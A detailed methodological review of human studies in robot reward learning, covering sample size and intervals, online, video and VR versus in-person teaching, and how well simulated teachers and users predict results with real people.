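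Reporting an interval, rather than only whether a result is significant, would prevent many misreadings. Suppose a sample's average gain is 5 points. With 12 people, the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 11.4, so the new method might be slightly harmful or very helpful. With 34 people, it runs from 1.5 to 8.5. Intervals are just as useful in very large studies. With 1,000 participants, a gain of 0.7 points would be significant, and the interval would show how small it was.

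When each person provides many labels or several runs, a mixed model keeps the levels apart. For run $j$ of teacher $i$, it describes the robot's score as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + u_i + (b + v_i)\,x_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 for the new method and 0 for the old one. The term $u_i$ is how well this teacher does in general, $v_i$ is how far their gain from the new method differs from the average gain $b$, and $e_{ij}$ is luck in training. The model judges $b$ against the variation between people, so adding runs can't make it overconfident. Leaving out $v_i$ would assume that everyone gains equally, and would bring part of the problem back.

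Laboratories that can't recruit enough people alone can pool their data. Suppose four groups each test the example's two methods on 12 people. If each analyses its own data, there is an 81% chance that some will find a significant difference and others won't, and readers will think the results conflict. Together they have 48 participants and 92% power. To pool their data, the groups need to use the same procedure, share results that weren't significant, and report enough detail. Studies often don't report enough, and several of the meta-analyses that Leichtmann and colleagues reviewed had to drop studies because basic statistics were missing. Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues, in *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*, propose a standard format for such details, which authors could put in an appendix when the paper has no room.

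Pooling can also widen the range of teachers, but only if the groups recruit differently. Four samples of robotics students would give a narrower interval but would not show whether anyone else could teach the robot. If one group recruited warehouse staff and another recruited retired people, the model could include the site as a further source of variation, and the researchers could see whether the gain also appeared outside the university.

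## Can online, video and simulated-robot studies replace teaching a robot in person?

An online study can recruit hundreds of people in a few days, including people who would never visit a robotics laboratory. But teaching through a screen is a different experience from teaching beside the robot, and how different depends on the format.

| Format | What the teacher does | What is missing compared with teaching in person |
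|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Steers a real robot over the internet | Touch, a direct view of the scene, personal risk |
| Virtual reality (VR) | Moves around a simulated robot and sees it in depth | Touch, weight, personal risk |
| Simulation on a flat screen | Guides a simulated robot with a mouse or gamepad | The same as in VR, plus depth and natural movement |
| Recorded video | Watches and judges | The same as on a flat screen, plus timing and any effect on the robot |

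In much of reward learning, people normally teach through video. Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared clips of simulated robots, so teaching in person was not an option. The format matters more when the robot will work in someone's kitchen, because a person standing next to it may mind things that don't bother someone watching a video.

### The same robot, live and on video

Woods, Walters and colleagues (2006), in *Methodological Issues in HRI* (human-robot interaction), tested 42 people in a rented flat furnished as a home. A robot brought a snack from several directions to each person, who also watched videos of the robot approaching an actor. Half the participants saw the live robot first. All participants rated each approach for comfort from 1 to 5, and the table shows the averages for people standing against a wall.

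| Direction | Live | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 3.33 | 3.62 |
| Front left | 4.05 | 4.14 |
| Front right | 4.19 | 4.29 |

The order is the same in both columns, and no live rating differed significantly from its video counterpart. Efficiency ratings were less consistent between the two trials. For people seated at a table, participants rated approaches from the front as significantly more efficient than approaches from behind in the video trial (p = 0.003), but not in the live trial (p = 0.52).

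*Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*, an earlier pilot by the same team (Woods, Walters and colleagues), reports each person's answers. A robot brought a television remote control to 15 people, and 14 of them named a favourite direction of approach both live and on video. The totals were identical in the two formats, with seven people preferring the right, six the left and one the front, but only eight of the 14 gave the same answer both times. With these totals, two unrelated sets of answers would match 44% of the time on average, so a match of 57% is not much better than chance. Answers about the least-liked direction matched more often (85%), but nearly everybody chose the front, so chance alone would give 74%.

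Video therefore reproduced the group's preferences much better than each person's. Some of the individual mismatches are probably due to indifference, since Woods and colleagues report that people had no strong preference between left and right. The mismatches matter if a robot has to learn its owner's preference, but a manufacturer choosing one default direction needs only the group totals.

### Vid2Real

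Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *VID2REAL HRI*, designed an online study to match a live one as closely as they could. A four-legged robot walks up to a door and needs a passer-by to press the button that opens it. It waits silently, asks for help aloud, turns its head towards the person and then the door, or both looks and asks. The researchers filmed all four versions from the passer-by's viewpoint, at the spot where the live study would take place.

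First, 385 people watched all four videos online and rated the robot's social intelligence from 1 to 5. Then 26 other people met the real robot. Half of them (13) met the silent version, and the other 13 met the version that looks and asks.

| | Silent | Looks and asks |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating online | 3.15 | 3.83 |
| Average rating live | 3.43 | 3.95 |
| Opened the door live | 1 of 13 | 11 of 13 |

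The ratings differed in the same direction in both studies (p = 0.047 in the live one). How much people would help was harder to predict from the online study. Online viewers rated how well the person in the video represented what they would have done, which was taken as a measure of willingness to help. The silent robot averaged 3.37, above the middle of the scale, but almost nobody helped it in person. A viewer has nothing else to look at, but a passer-by may not realise that the robot needs help. In the live study, some people never saw the robot turn its head, and others walked at a pace that made it miss the right moment to act.

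Hauser and colleagues also used the online ratings to estimate how many participants a live study would need for 95% power.

| Versions compared | Estimated participants |
|---|---|
| Looks and asks, silent | 22 |
| Asks, silent | 32 |
| Looks, silent | 36 |
| Looks and asks, looks | 70 |
| Looks, asks | 6,902 |

Given the estimate of 6,902, a live comparison of looking and asking on this scale would be a waste of time. Their average online ratings were almost the same (3.60 and 3.61).

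The estimate of 22 people is too low, however, because it uses effect sizes from online participants who each rated every version, while the live study compared two separate groups. From the published averages and spreads, the silent robot and the one that looks and asks differ by about 0.93 standard deviations. Detecting that difference between two groups with 95% power would take about 62 people in total, and 22 people would give only about 55% power. The live study found a significant difference with 26 people, but that result was more likely than not even at the lower power, so it doesn't confirm the estimate.

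### The same preference queries in VR and on a flat screen

The closest test to reward learning comes from de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*. They showed 31 people pairs of paths that a small wheeled robot could take past a standing person. Everyone judged the same 25 pairs once in a VR headset, once on video from the standing person's viewpoint and once on video from above, with the interfaces in random order. This gave 2,325 answers.

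People liked VR best. They felt more confident in their judgements with VR than with either kind of video, and 81.2% ranked it first for usefulness. That is 26 out of 32 people, so the rankings apparently include a participant whom the researchers excluded because of technical problems. No interface was clearly easier to use than the others.

Participants' answers matched on 69.2% of pairs between VR and the view from above, 68.6% between VR and the eye-level video, and 67.0% between the two videos. De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change with the interface. They may be right, but nobody judged the same pair twice in the same interface, so we don't know how often people repeat their own answers. A person who gives their usual answer 81% of the time would agree with themselves on only 69% of pairs, even with the same interface.

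The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random slips shouldn't favour one kind of path. When people switched their choice, they tended to prefer shorter, straighter paths on the flat screen, some of which passed closer to the standing person, and roomier paths in VR. The researchers didn't test these differences for significance, though, because they hadn't controlled how the two paths in a pair differed.

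They then trained one navigation policy on the answers from each interface, plus one without any preferences, and ran each policy 1,000 times in simulation.

| Policy trained on | Closest distance to the person | Path length | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VR | 1.33 m | 4.9 m | 5.8% |
| Video from above | 1.20 m | 4.9 m | 5.8% |
| Eye-level video | 1.28 m | 5.4 m | 4.9% |
| No preferences | 1.25 m | 4.9 m | 5.2% |

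The VR policy kept 13 centimetres further from the person than the policy taught from above, which is consistent with people's answers. But the eye-level policy took the longest paths, even though people had leaned towards shorter paths on both kinds of video. With only one policy per interface, chance variation in training could explain either result. De Heuvel and colleagues credit the VR policy with the best balance of efficiency and safety, but it didn't reduce collisions, and the small differences in collision rate could be due to chance.

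The robot was simulated in all three interfaces, so the study can't show whether VR answers are closer to the ones people would give in a room with a real robot.

### When the teacher has to act

*Virtual reality check* (Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme, 2023) compared a real robot guide with simulated ones. Thirty people followed the guide around a small art gallery, ten in a real room, ten in VR and ten in a screen game played with a gamepad. On the way to the first painting, they stayed an average of 0.74 metres from the real robot, 0.98 metres from the VR robot and 1.98 metres from the on-screen robot. By the fifth painting, the distances no longer differed significantly.

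Much of the distance that the screen group kept from the robot probably came from the equipment, although researchers often read distance as a sign of distrust. Six of the ten people in that group had never used a gamepad, and two said they stood back to fit both the robot and the painting on the screen. People who teach a simulated robot therefore need time to practise with the controls before researchers record their feedback. Questionnaire ratings of trust and engagement did not differ significantly between the three settings, but with ten people per group, a comparison of two settings has 80% power only for differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

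Demonstrations and corrections depend even more on the equipment, because the teacher's movements are the data. During the pandemic, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) replaced a physical robot arm with a simulated one that 12 participants dragged around on a screen. It compared the participants' teaching with the researchers' own in the same simulator. The researchers had selected sets of their own demonstrations whose errors were similar to those from the physical arm, so that similarity isn't evidence that people teach as well by dragging a simulated arm as by moving a real one.

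Demonstrations are easier to give without a robot. In *AR2-D2* (2023), ten people demonstrated two tasks without a robot in an average of 22.1 and 29.5 seconds. Guiding a real arm by hand took 41.6 and 61.4 seconds, with about the same chance of success. The 24 participants in *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods* (2024) also reported less workload when they drew with a hand-held marker than when they guided a robot arm to draw. Controlling an arm from a distance is harder than guiding it by hand, at least at first. People in *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) needed more practice with VR controls or a spacemouse, a hand-held device for steering in three dimensions, than with hand guidance (p = 0.038). A teaching time measured without the real arm can therefore be too low or too high, depending on what replaces it.

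Working remotely can also help people teach. In *Human and robot perception in large-scale learning from demonstration* (2011), people who taught a robot to get through a maze over a web interface did significantly better when they saw only what the robot could perceive. Somebody in the room sees more than the robot and may rely on a landmark that its sensors miss. If the robot's users will be in the room with it, a web study with the restricted view could make the learning method look better than it will be in use.

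Running a teaching experiment with both a virtual character and a physical robot doesn't isolate the effect of the robot if other things change too. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had a learner signal its best guess at the next action, so that people could see what it had learned. They tested this feedback with a virtual character, then with a physical robot that signaled with its gaze. The feedback could help teachers, but because the signal also changed, it is hard to tell how much the physical robot mattered.

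### Who is answering online?

In a laboratory, the researcher can see that a person gave the answers. Hauser and colleagues excluded 35 of their 420 online recruits for incomplete answers or cheating, but did not say whether any were bots. *Too good to be true* (2024), a study of how people react to gifts from robots, lists sophisticated bots and declining data quality among the risks of online recruitment. The highest age given by the 100 online viewers in *More than Chit-Chat* (2024) was 104, which is possible but could easily be a careless entry.

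A program that clicks at random gets about half of all preference queries right, so the known-answer questions used to filter crowd labels would usually catch it. A worker who passes the clips to a vision-language model (VLM) would be much harder to catch, because known-answer questions tend to be easy and GPT-5's labels were about 85% accurate on the easier pairs in Kadokawa and colleagues' experiment. This risk is inferred from what such models can do, not from a measured rate of cheating. If workers did this often, a study meant to compare a VLM's labels with people's would partly be comparing them with another VLM's labels.

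Attention checks only partly solve the problem, because experienced workers learn to pass them without concentrating on the rest of the study. Payment can also distort answers. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), online participants bet on whether a robot would succeed, and their pay depended on what the study counted as success. The paper acknowledges that participants may have guessed the researchers' standard instead of using their own. Paying labellers for agreement with an expert would create the same problem in a preference study.

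### Which questions carry over?

| Question | Does the answer carry over to teaching in person? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which recorded motion does a group prefer? | Usually | Measured in live and video trials |
| Which motion does one person prefer? | Uncertain | Measured, but in small samples or without a baseline |
| How much do people trust the robot? | Sometimes | Measured, but mostly outside teaching |
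| How would people physically correct it? | Probably poorly | Time and effort measured, effect on the learned reward inferred |
| When would a person step in? | Not from video, perhaps from interactive simulation | Inferred |
| What feels safe beside the robot? | Probably poorly | Mostly inferred |

Studies disagree on whether people trust a robot more or less when they meet it in person. In *Investigating the Validity of Online Robot Evaluations* (Babel, Asenbauer and colleagues, 2021), 29 people judged three service robots online and then in a laboratory. Trust and fear were similar in both settings, but the differences between the robots in reliability and in people's intention to use them changed. The review *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) found that 63.1% of combined results favoured physical robots and 6.1% went against them.

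*Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) found the reverse with an assistant that talks people through a repair. Ratings of its trustworthiness and competence averaged 5.74 online and 4.87 in person (p = 0.037), while helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly. In-person participants also had to handle real wires and remember spoken instructions, so the harder task may have lowered their trust. Because studies have found differences in both directions, researchers can't correct online ratings by a fixed amount.

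The reason for treating timing separately comes from an example in the study of robot failures. In a video, a robot that should fetch a water bottle first picks up a stapler, then corrects itself and succeeds. In person, somebody might stop the robot as soon as it touches the stapler, never see the recovery, and so give different feedback. An interactive simulation could let people intervene, but they may wait longer than they would in person because no real object can break.

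Researchers mostly have to infer safety from video and VR studies because the robot can't hit anyone in them. In Plomin and colleagues' study, participants initially stayed closer to the real robot than to the VR one, the opposite of what one would expect. But the robot was an armless guide that talked about paintings, so this is weak evidence of how people would behave next to a fast industrial arm.

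Researchers can combine the formats in one study and measure how their results differ. In *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning* (2024), eight people each labelled ten pairs of movements after trials with a physical robot arm, then 190 more from video. If each person also judged videos of the ten physical pairs, and judged a few pairs twice in the same format, researchers could separate the effect of video from people's ordinary inconsistency. This would add only a few minutes to each session.

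## What would make a benchmark result carry over to real teachers?

Researchers can check a simulated teacher much as they would check a video study, by running part of the experiment with people too and comparing the results. They can compare three things:

- In the answer test, they show people and the simulated teacher the same clips and compare the answers, including ties, mistakes and delays.
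- In the performance test, they train the same learner with both teachers and compare the scores it reaches.
- In the ranking test, they do this with several learners and check whether both teachers put them in the same order.

Research on search engines, which also uses simulated users, draws similar distinctions. *Validating Search Query Simulations* (2026) distinguishes between simulations whose data resemble real users' data and simulations that reproduce a system's performance, measured by scores or by rankings. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) treats predicting performance with real users as the ultimate measure of a simulator. When the purpose is to compare systems, its main criterion is whether the simulator helps to find the best one. Reward-learning benchmarks are also mainly meant for comparing systems, so the ranking test matters most for them.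 A company that needs to know how often its robot will drop a mug needs the performance test.

### Passing one test and failing another

Suppose people and two simulated teachers each train robots with four methods. The table gives invented success rates in percent.

| Method | People | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 90 | 68 |
| B | 66 | 84 | 69 |
| C | 62 | 78 | 61 |
| D | 50 | 71 | 52 |

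Simulator 1 overstates every score by 16 to 21 points, so it fails the performance test, but it ranks them correctly. Simulator 2 is within 3 points on every score, but it wrongly ranks B above A.

Passing the answer test doesn't guarantee either of the other results. A simulator may match people on 97 of 100 clips but differ on the three that show a behaviour the robot will later exploit, such as the spoon behind the head in the feeding task.

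A simulator can also rank methods well without resembling people. In *SimEval-IR*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured realism and ranking separately for four simulated searchers. To measure realism, Zerhoudi used a classifier to distinguish their search sessions from 1,257 real ones, where a score of 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. To measure ranking, Zerhoudi used each simulated searcher to rank ten search systems and compared the order with one based on human judgements of relevance. The last column gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders match exactly and averages 0 for random orders.

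| What the simulated searcher does | Classifier's score | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks by position and relevance | 0.577 | 0.778 |
| Stops once satisfied | 0.768 | 0.822 |
| Clicks by position only | 0.747 | −0.067 |
| Imitates a language model's habits | 0.804 | 0.956 |

The simulated searcher that was easiest to spot produced the best ranking of systems. The one that clicks by position ignores relevance, so its clicks can't be used to distinguish good systems from bad ones, however natural the clicks look. Over two data sets, the classifier's score had a correlation of only 0.09 with tau. The difference in how far down the page people and simulators click was a better guide to tau, with a correlation of −0.43.

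These correlations use 48 data points, but they come from only four simulators on two data sets, so they are weaker evidence than 48 independent points would be. Zerhoudi also made the ten search systems by mixing correct results with different amounts of noise, which probably made them easier to rank than real ones.

### Counting reversed pairs

If $C$ pairs of methods are in the same order with both teachers and $D$ pairs are reversed, then for $n$ methods

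$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Four methods form six pairs. Simulator 2 reverses the order of only one pair, A and B, so its tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau would be 0.33 with two reversed pairs and 0 with three. In the CooT study of the cooking game, four of the six pairs reversed in the Coordination Ring layout when people replaced the simulated partners, so tau was −0.33.

With so few methods, a high tau is weak evidence. A random order gives 0.67 or better one time in six, and a perfect match one time in 24. Tau also counts all reversals equally. Choosing B because simulator 2 ranks it first loses 4 points with people, but relying on a simulator that ranked D first would lose 20, so it makes sense to report this loss alongside tau.

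A study with people only estimates the true order of the methods. Suppose four methods have true average success rates of 60, 62, 64 and 66, and the difference between any two has a standard deviation of 10 points across people. If 12 people each use all four methods, their results will put an average of 0.9 of the six pairs of methods in the wrong order. Even a simulator that ranks the methods correctly would then have an average tau of only 0.69 with the study's order. With 50 people, the average would be 0.92. A small study therefore can't distinguish a perfect simulator from one that gets a pair wrong.

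*SAPS* (2026) shows how unstable such rankings can be. It compares remote control of a robot with three methods that share control between the person and a program. Among 14 people using a simulated robot, only the Cosine method ranked significantly above remote control. Among 13 people using a real robot, only Takeover did. Takeover got six first-place votes in the real-robot group, and the other two shared methods got four and three. But if people liked all three equally, the top one would still get six or more of the 13 votes about 70% of the time.

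Comparing more methods also helps, because it gives a more precise estimate of how well the simulated and real rankings agree. In *AutoSim* (2026), a simulated searcher's ranking of ten search systems had a rank correlation (tau) of 0.56 with the official ranking, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.85. With 15 systems, tau was 0.58 and the interval narrowed to between 0.28 and 0.79. Robot studies can't easily do this, because every extra method takes more of each participant's time.

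### 451 people and 31 simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran the answer and performance tests on a large scale. They used τ-bench (unrelated to Kendall's tau), a benchmark in which a language-model agent, not a robot, handles customer-service requests such as changing a flight or returning an order. Normally, another language model plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the same customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models, using the same agent throughout.

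The simulated customers were too cooperative. GPT-4o used polite words in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29%. Simulated customers also tended to volunteer details early and complain less. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, while most general-purpose simulators gave it a higher success rate, up to 77.8%. The four models trained to imitate people gave lower rates, but Zhou and colleagues think this is because those models followed the role-playing instructions poorly.

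Three separate groups of people completed every task, so the researchers could also measure how well people match each other. On a combined index from 0 to 100, people scored 92.7 and the best simulator scored 76.0. A robot-teaching study would need a similar human baseline, because a simulated teacher can't be expected to match people better than people match each other.

The answer and performance tests gave different results here too. Of the 16 simulators in the main comparison, GPT-4o came closest to people's success rates, with an average gap of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 between groups of people. But its writing style scored 31.5 out of 100 for similarity, compared with 87.4 for people. In a smaller experiment with 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. This brought its politeness down, closer to people's,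 but the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

The human data have weaknesses. Participants acted out somebody else's request, and all of them lived in the United States. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to filter out poor conversations. One author checked 51 conversations and considered 40 acceptable, but the filter had rejected six of those 40. As with the filtered crowd labels, the filter may have removed people who were merely unusual.

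The study doesn't test whether agents rank the same with simulated customers as with real ones, because people used only one agent. An agent that is especially good with vague or impatient customers might rank lower with simulated customers, who are neither vague nor impatient.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared nine AI assistants using 909 conversations in which they helped 107 people with maths or writing. When the simulated user was given a detailed profile of each person, its ratings had a rank correlation with people's ratings of 0.77 for maths and 0.70 for writing. But the profiles came from those same people's conversations, so the result doesn't show that the simulator could predict new users' ratings. *KnowSim* (2026) followed a similar procedure with different simulated users. On maths questions, its correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.45 across four measures,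 and none was statistically significant with 18 data points.

### A robot that hands things to people

The closest equivalent in robotics is smaller, and its participants take objects from a robot rather than teach it. *R2HandoverSim* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang group that trained cooking agents) tested four methods a robot arm can use to hand somebody an object. The receiver was first a simulated, motionless hand. Then 30 people each received five objects with every method, for 600 trials in total.

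| Method | Success in simulation | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Intent-Handover | 67.9% | 73.3% |
| Contact-Handover | 66.2% | 56.7% |
| FC-Handover | 59.6% | 63.3% |
| Handover-VA | 51.9% | 60.0% |

Intent-Handover came first in both tests, but Contact-Handover fell from second place to fourth. Two of the six pairs of methods changed order, so Kendall's tau is 0.33. A random order would score at least that high 37.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the simulation identified the best method, but a random order of four methods would also do so a quarter of the time.

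The exact value of tau depends on the outcomes of a few trials. Contact-Handover succeeded in 85 of 150 attempts with people, Handover-VA in 90 and FC-Handover in 95. Six more successes for Contact-Handover would have raised tau to 0.67, and eleven would have raised it to 1.

Something other than the simulated receiver may explain the reversal. Zhang and colleagues attribute Contact-Handover's drop to noisy sensors and calibration errors, whereas the simulation supplied exact object shapes. They attribute part of the other methods' improvement to people turning their wrists to make a handover work. Adding realistic sensor noise to the simulation would help separate the two causes. On safety, Contact-Handover had the fewest failures in simulation but the lowest rating from participants, an average of 2.4 out of 5.

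### Working up to new participants

Kaufmann and colleagues think simulated feedback should be a core part of evaluation but don't consider it sufficient. A team can combine it with human tests in five stages, so that the easiest tests to run catch as many problems as possible before anyone has to teach a robot.

1. Debug the learner with a perfect oracle. A failure here points to a bug, too few answers or a reward model that can't represent the goal, so recruiting people won't help.
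2. Stress the learner with mismatched teachers. A failure identifies an assumption the method depends on, and the pilot study should then measure whether people break it.
3. Fit a simulated teacher to pilot participants, using measured error rates, ties and delays, and have people answer some pairs twice. Their own consistency limits how closely a simulator could match them. A simulator that falls well short of that limit is probably built on the wrong model, for instance one that adds up rewards when people mainly judge how a clip ends.
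4. Predict the answers, scores and ranking that new participants will produce, and publish the predictions with the preregistered plan. If several simulators fit the pilot equally well but predict different rankings, the pilot was too small or asked the wrong questions.
5. Test the methods with the new participants.

If the simulator matched the pilot participants' answers but not those of the new participants in the last stage, it has probably learned quirks specific to the pilot group. If it predicted the new participants' answers but not the scores, the learner may have produced clips unlike those in the pilot, or people may have changed how they taught as the robot improved. If the scores were wrong but the ranking was right, the simulator is still useful for choosing a method. If the ranking was wrong by more than chance would explain, researchers shouldn't use the simulator to choose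 between these methods, even if its answers look human.

Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend using one set of human data to improve a simulator and a separate set to test it. To keep the human test small, they suggest that researchers compare agents broadly with simulators, have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the ranking holds.

A failed test can also show how to repair the simulator. In *Assistive VR Gym* (2020), eight people used virtual reality to interact with assistive robots that had trained with simulated humans. The robots had unexpected shortcomings, and the researchers found that the simulated humans' bodies did not represent real people's well enough. Robots that trained with improved simulated humans did much better. A repair like this uses data from the people who exposed the fault, so the next test needs new participants.

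Simulated teachers based on language models also need to be checked for differences between experimental conditions. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) found that simulated users who start with the same description can effectively become different people under different conditions. When researchers compare two methods, the difference in results may then come partly from the teachers. For example, a vision-language model that remembers earlier clips might judge more leniently after watching a clumsy robot. Researchers can prevent this by using a fresh prompt for every pair of clips, but they would also lose any realistic change in the teacher's standards.

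### What another laboratory needs

To repeat a teaching study, a second laboratory needs the original materials, not just the average scores. Each of these materials lets it check something different.

| Material | What it helps to check |
|---|---|
| Raw labels, with an anonymous code for each teacher | Differences between people, and anyone who always clicks the same option |
| Discarded answers, with the reason | Whether filtering removed honest disagreement |
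| Instructions and example answers | Which goal people were judging |
| The interface | What people could and couldn't see |
| The clips, in the order shown | Whether earlier clips influenced later answers |
| The time of every question and answer | Delay, fatigue and uneven labelling |
| Code, settings, prompts and the exact simulator version | Whether the same program gives the same result |

To illustrate why the interface matters, Kaufmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which labellers couldn't judge depth in a flat video, so the learned reward missed the intended behaviour. They also note that many papers don't say who gave the feedback.

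Existing work covers different parts of this list. Zerhoudi's software records the data version, settings and random seeds of every run, and any data it drops. For one set of search records, it dropped 14,311 sessions for being too short, a number that papers using those records rarely report. Dou and colleagues released their data, annotation tools and code. Zhou and colleagues want benchmark reports to describe the people used for comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest shared software for collecting crowd labels while a learner trains, which would help laboratories use the same interface.

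### Cost, privacy and ageing benchmarks

Cost is the most obvious objection to testing with people. In Dou and colleagues' study, the whole human data set cost about $10,000. A human conversation cost $5.33 for maths and $6.50 for writing, while one with the profile-based simulator cost 9 or 10 cents. That difference is a good reason to save human tests for the final comparison.

Privacy limits what researchers can release. A recording may include a participant's voice or kitchen, and detailed questionnaire answers can identify somebody even without a name. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) withholds the text of conversations but promises to release their identifiers, the labels, simulated messages, prompts and code. A robotics group could similarly publish labels and simulated clips but restrict access to videos from people's homes. Giving each participant a new code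 in every data set would make it harder to link their answers across studies.

Benchmarks also become outdated. Later audits found faults in the tasks and rewards of τ-bench, and Zerhoudi warns that relevance judgements become dated as search collections change. In reward learning, the labelled clips in a released dataset may eventually show robots that nobody uses any more. Collecting a small set of new answers from time to time would help, but the new teachers may be stricter or more careful than the old ones. If each new group also taught a few of the older methods, researchers could see how much of a change in scores came from the change of teachers.
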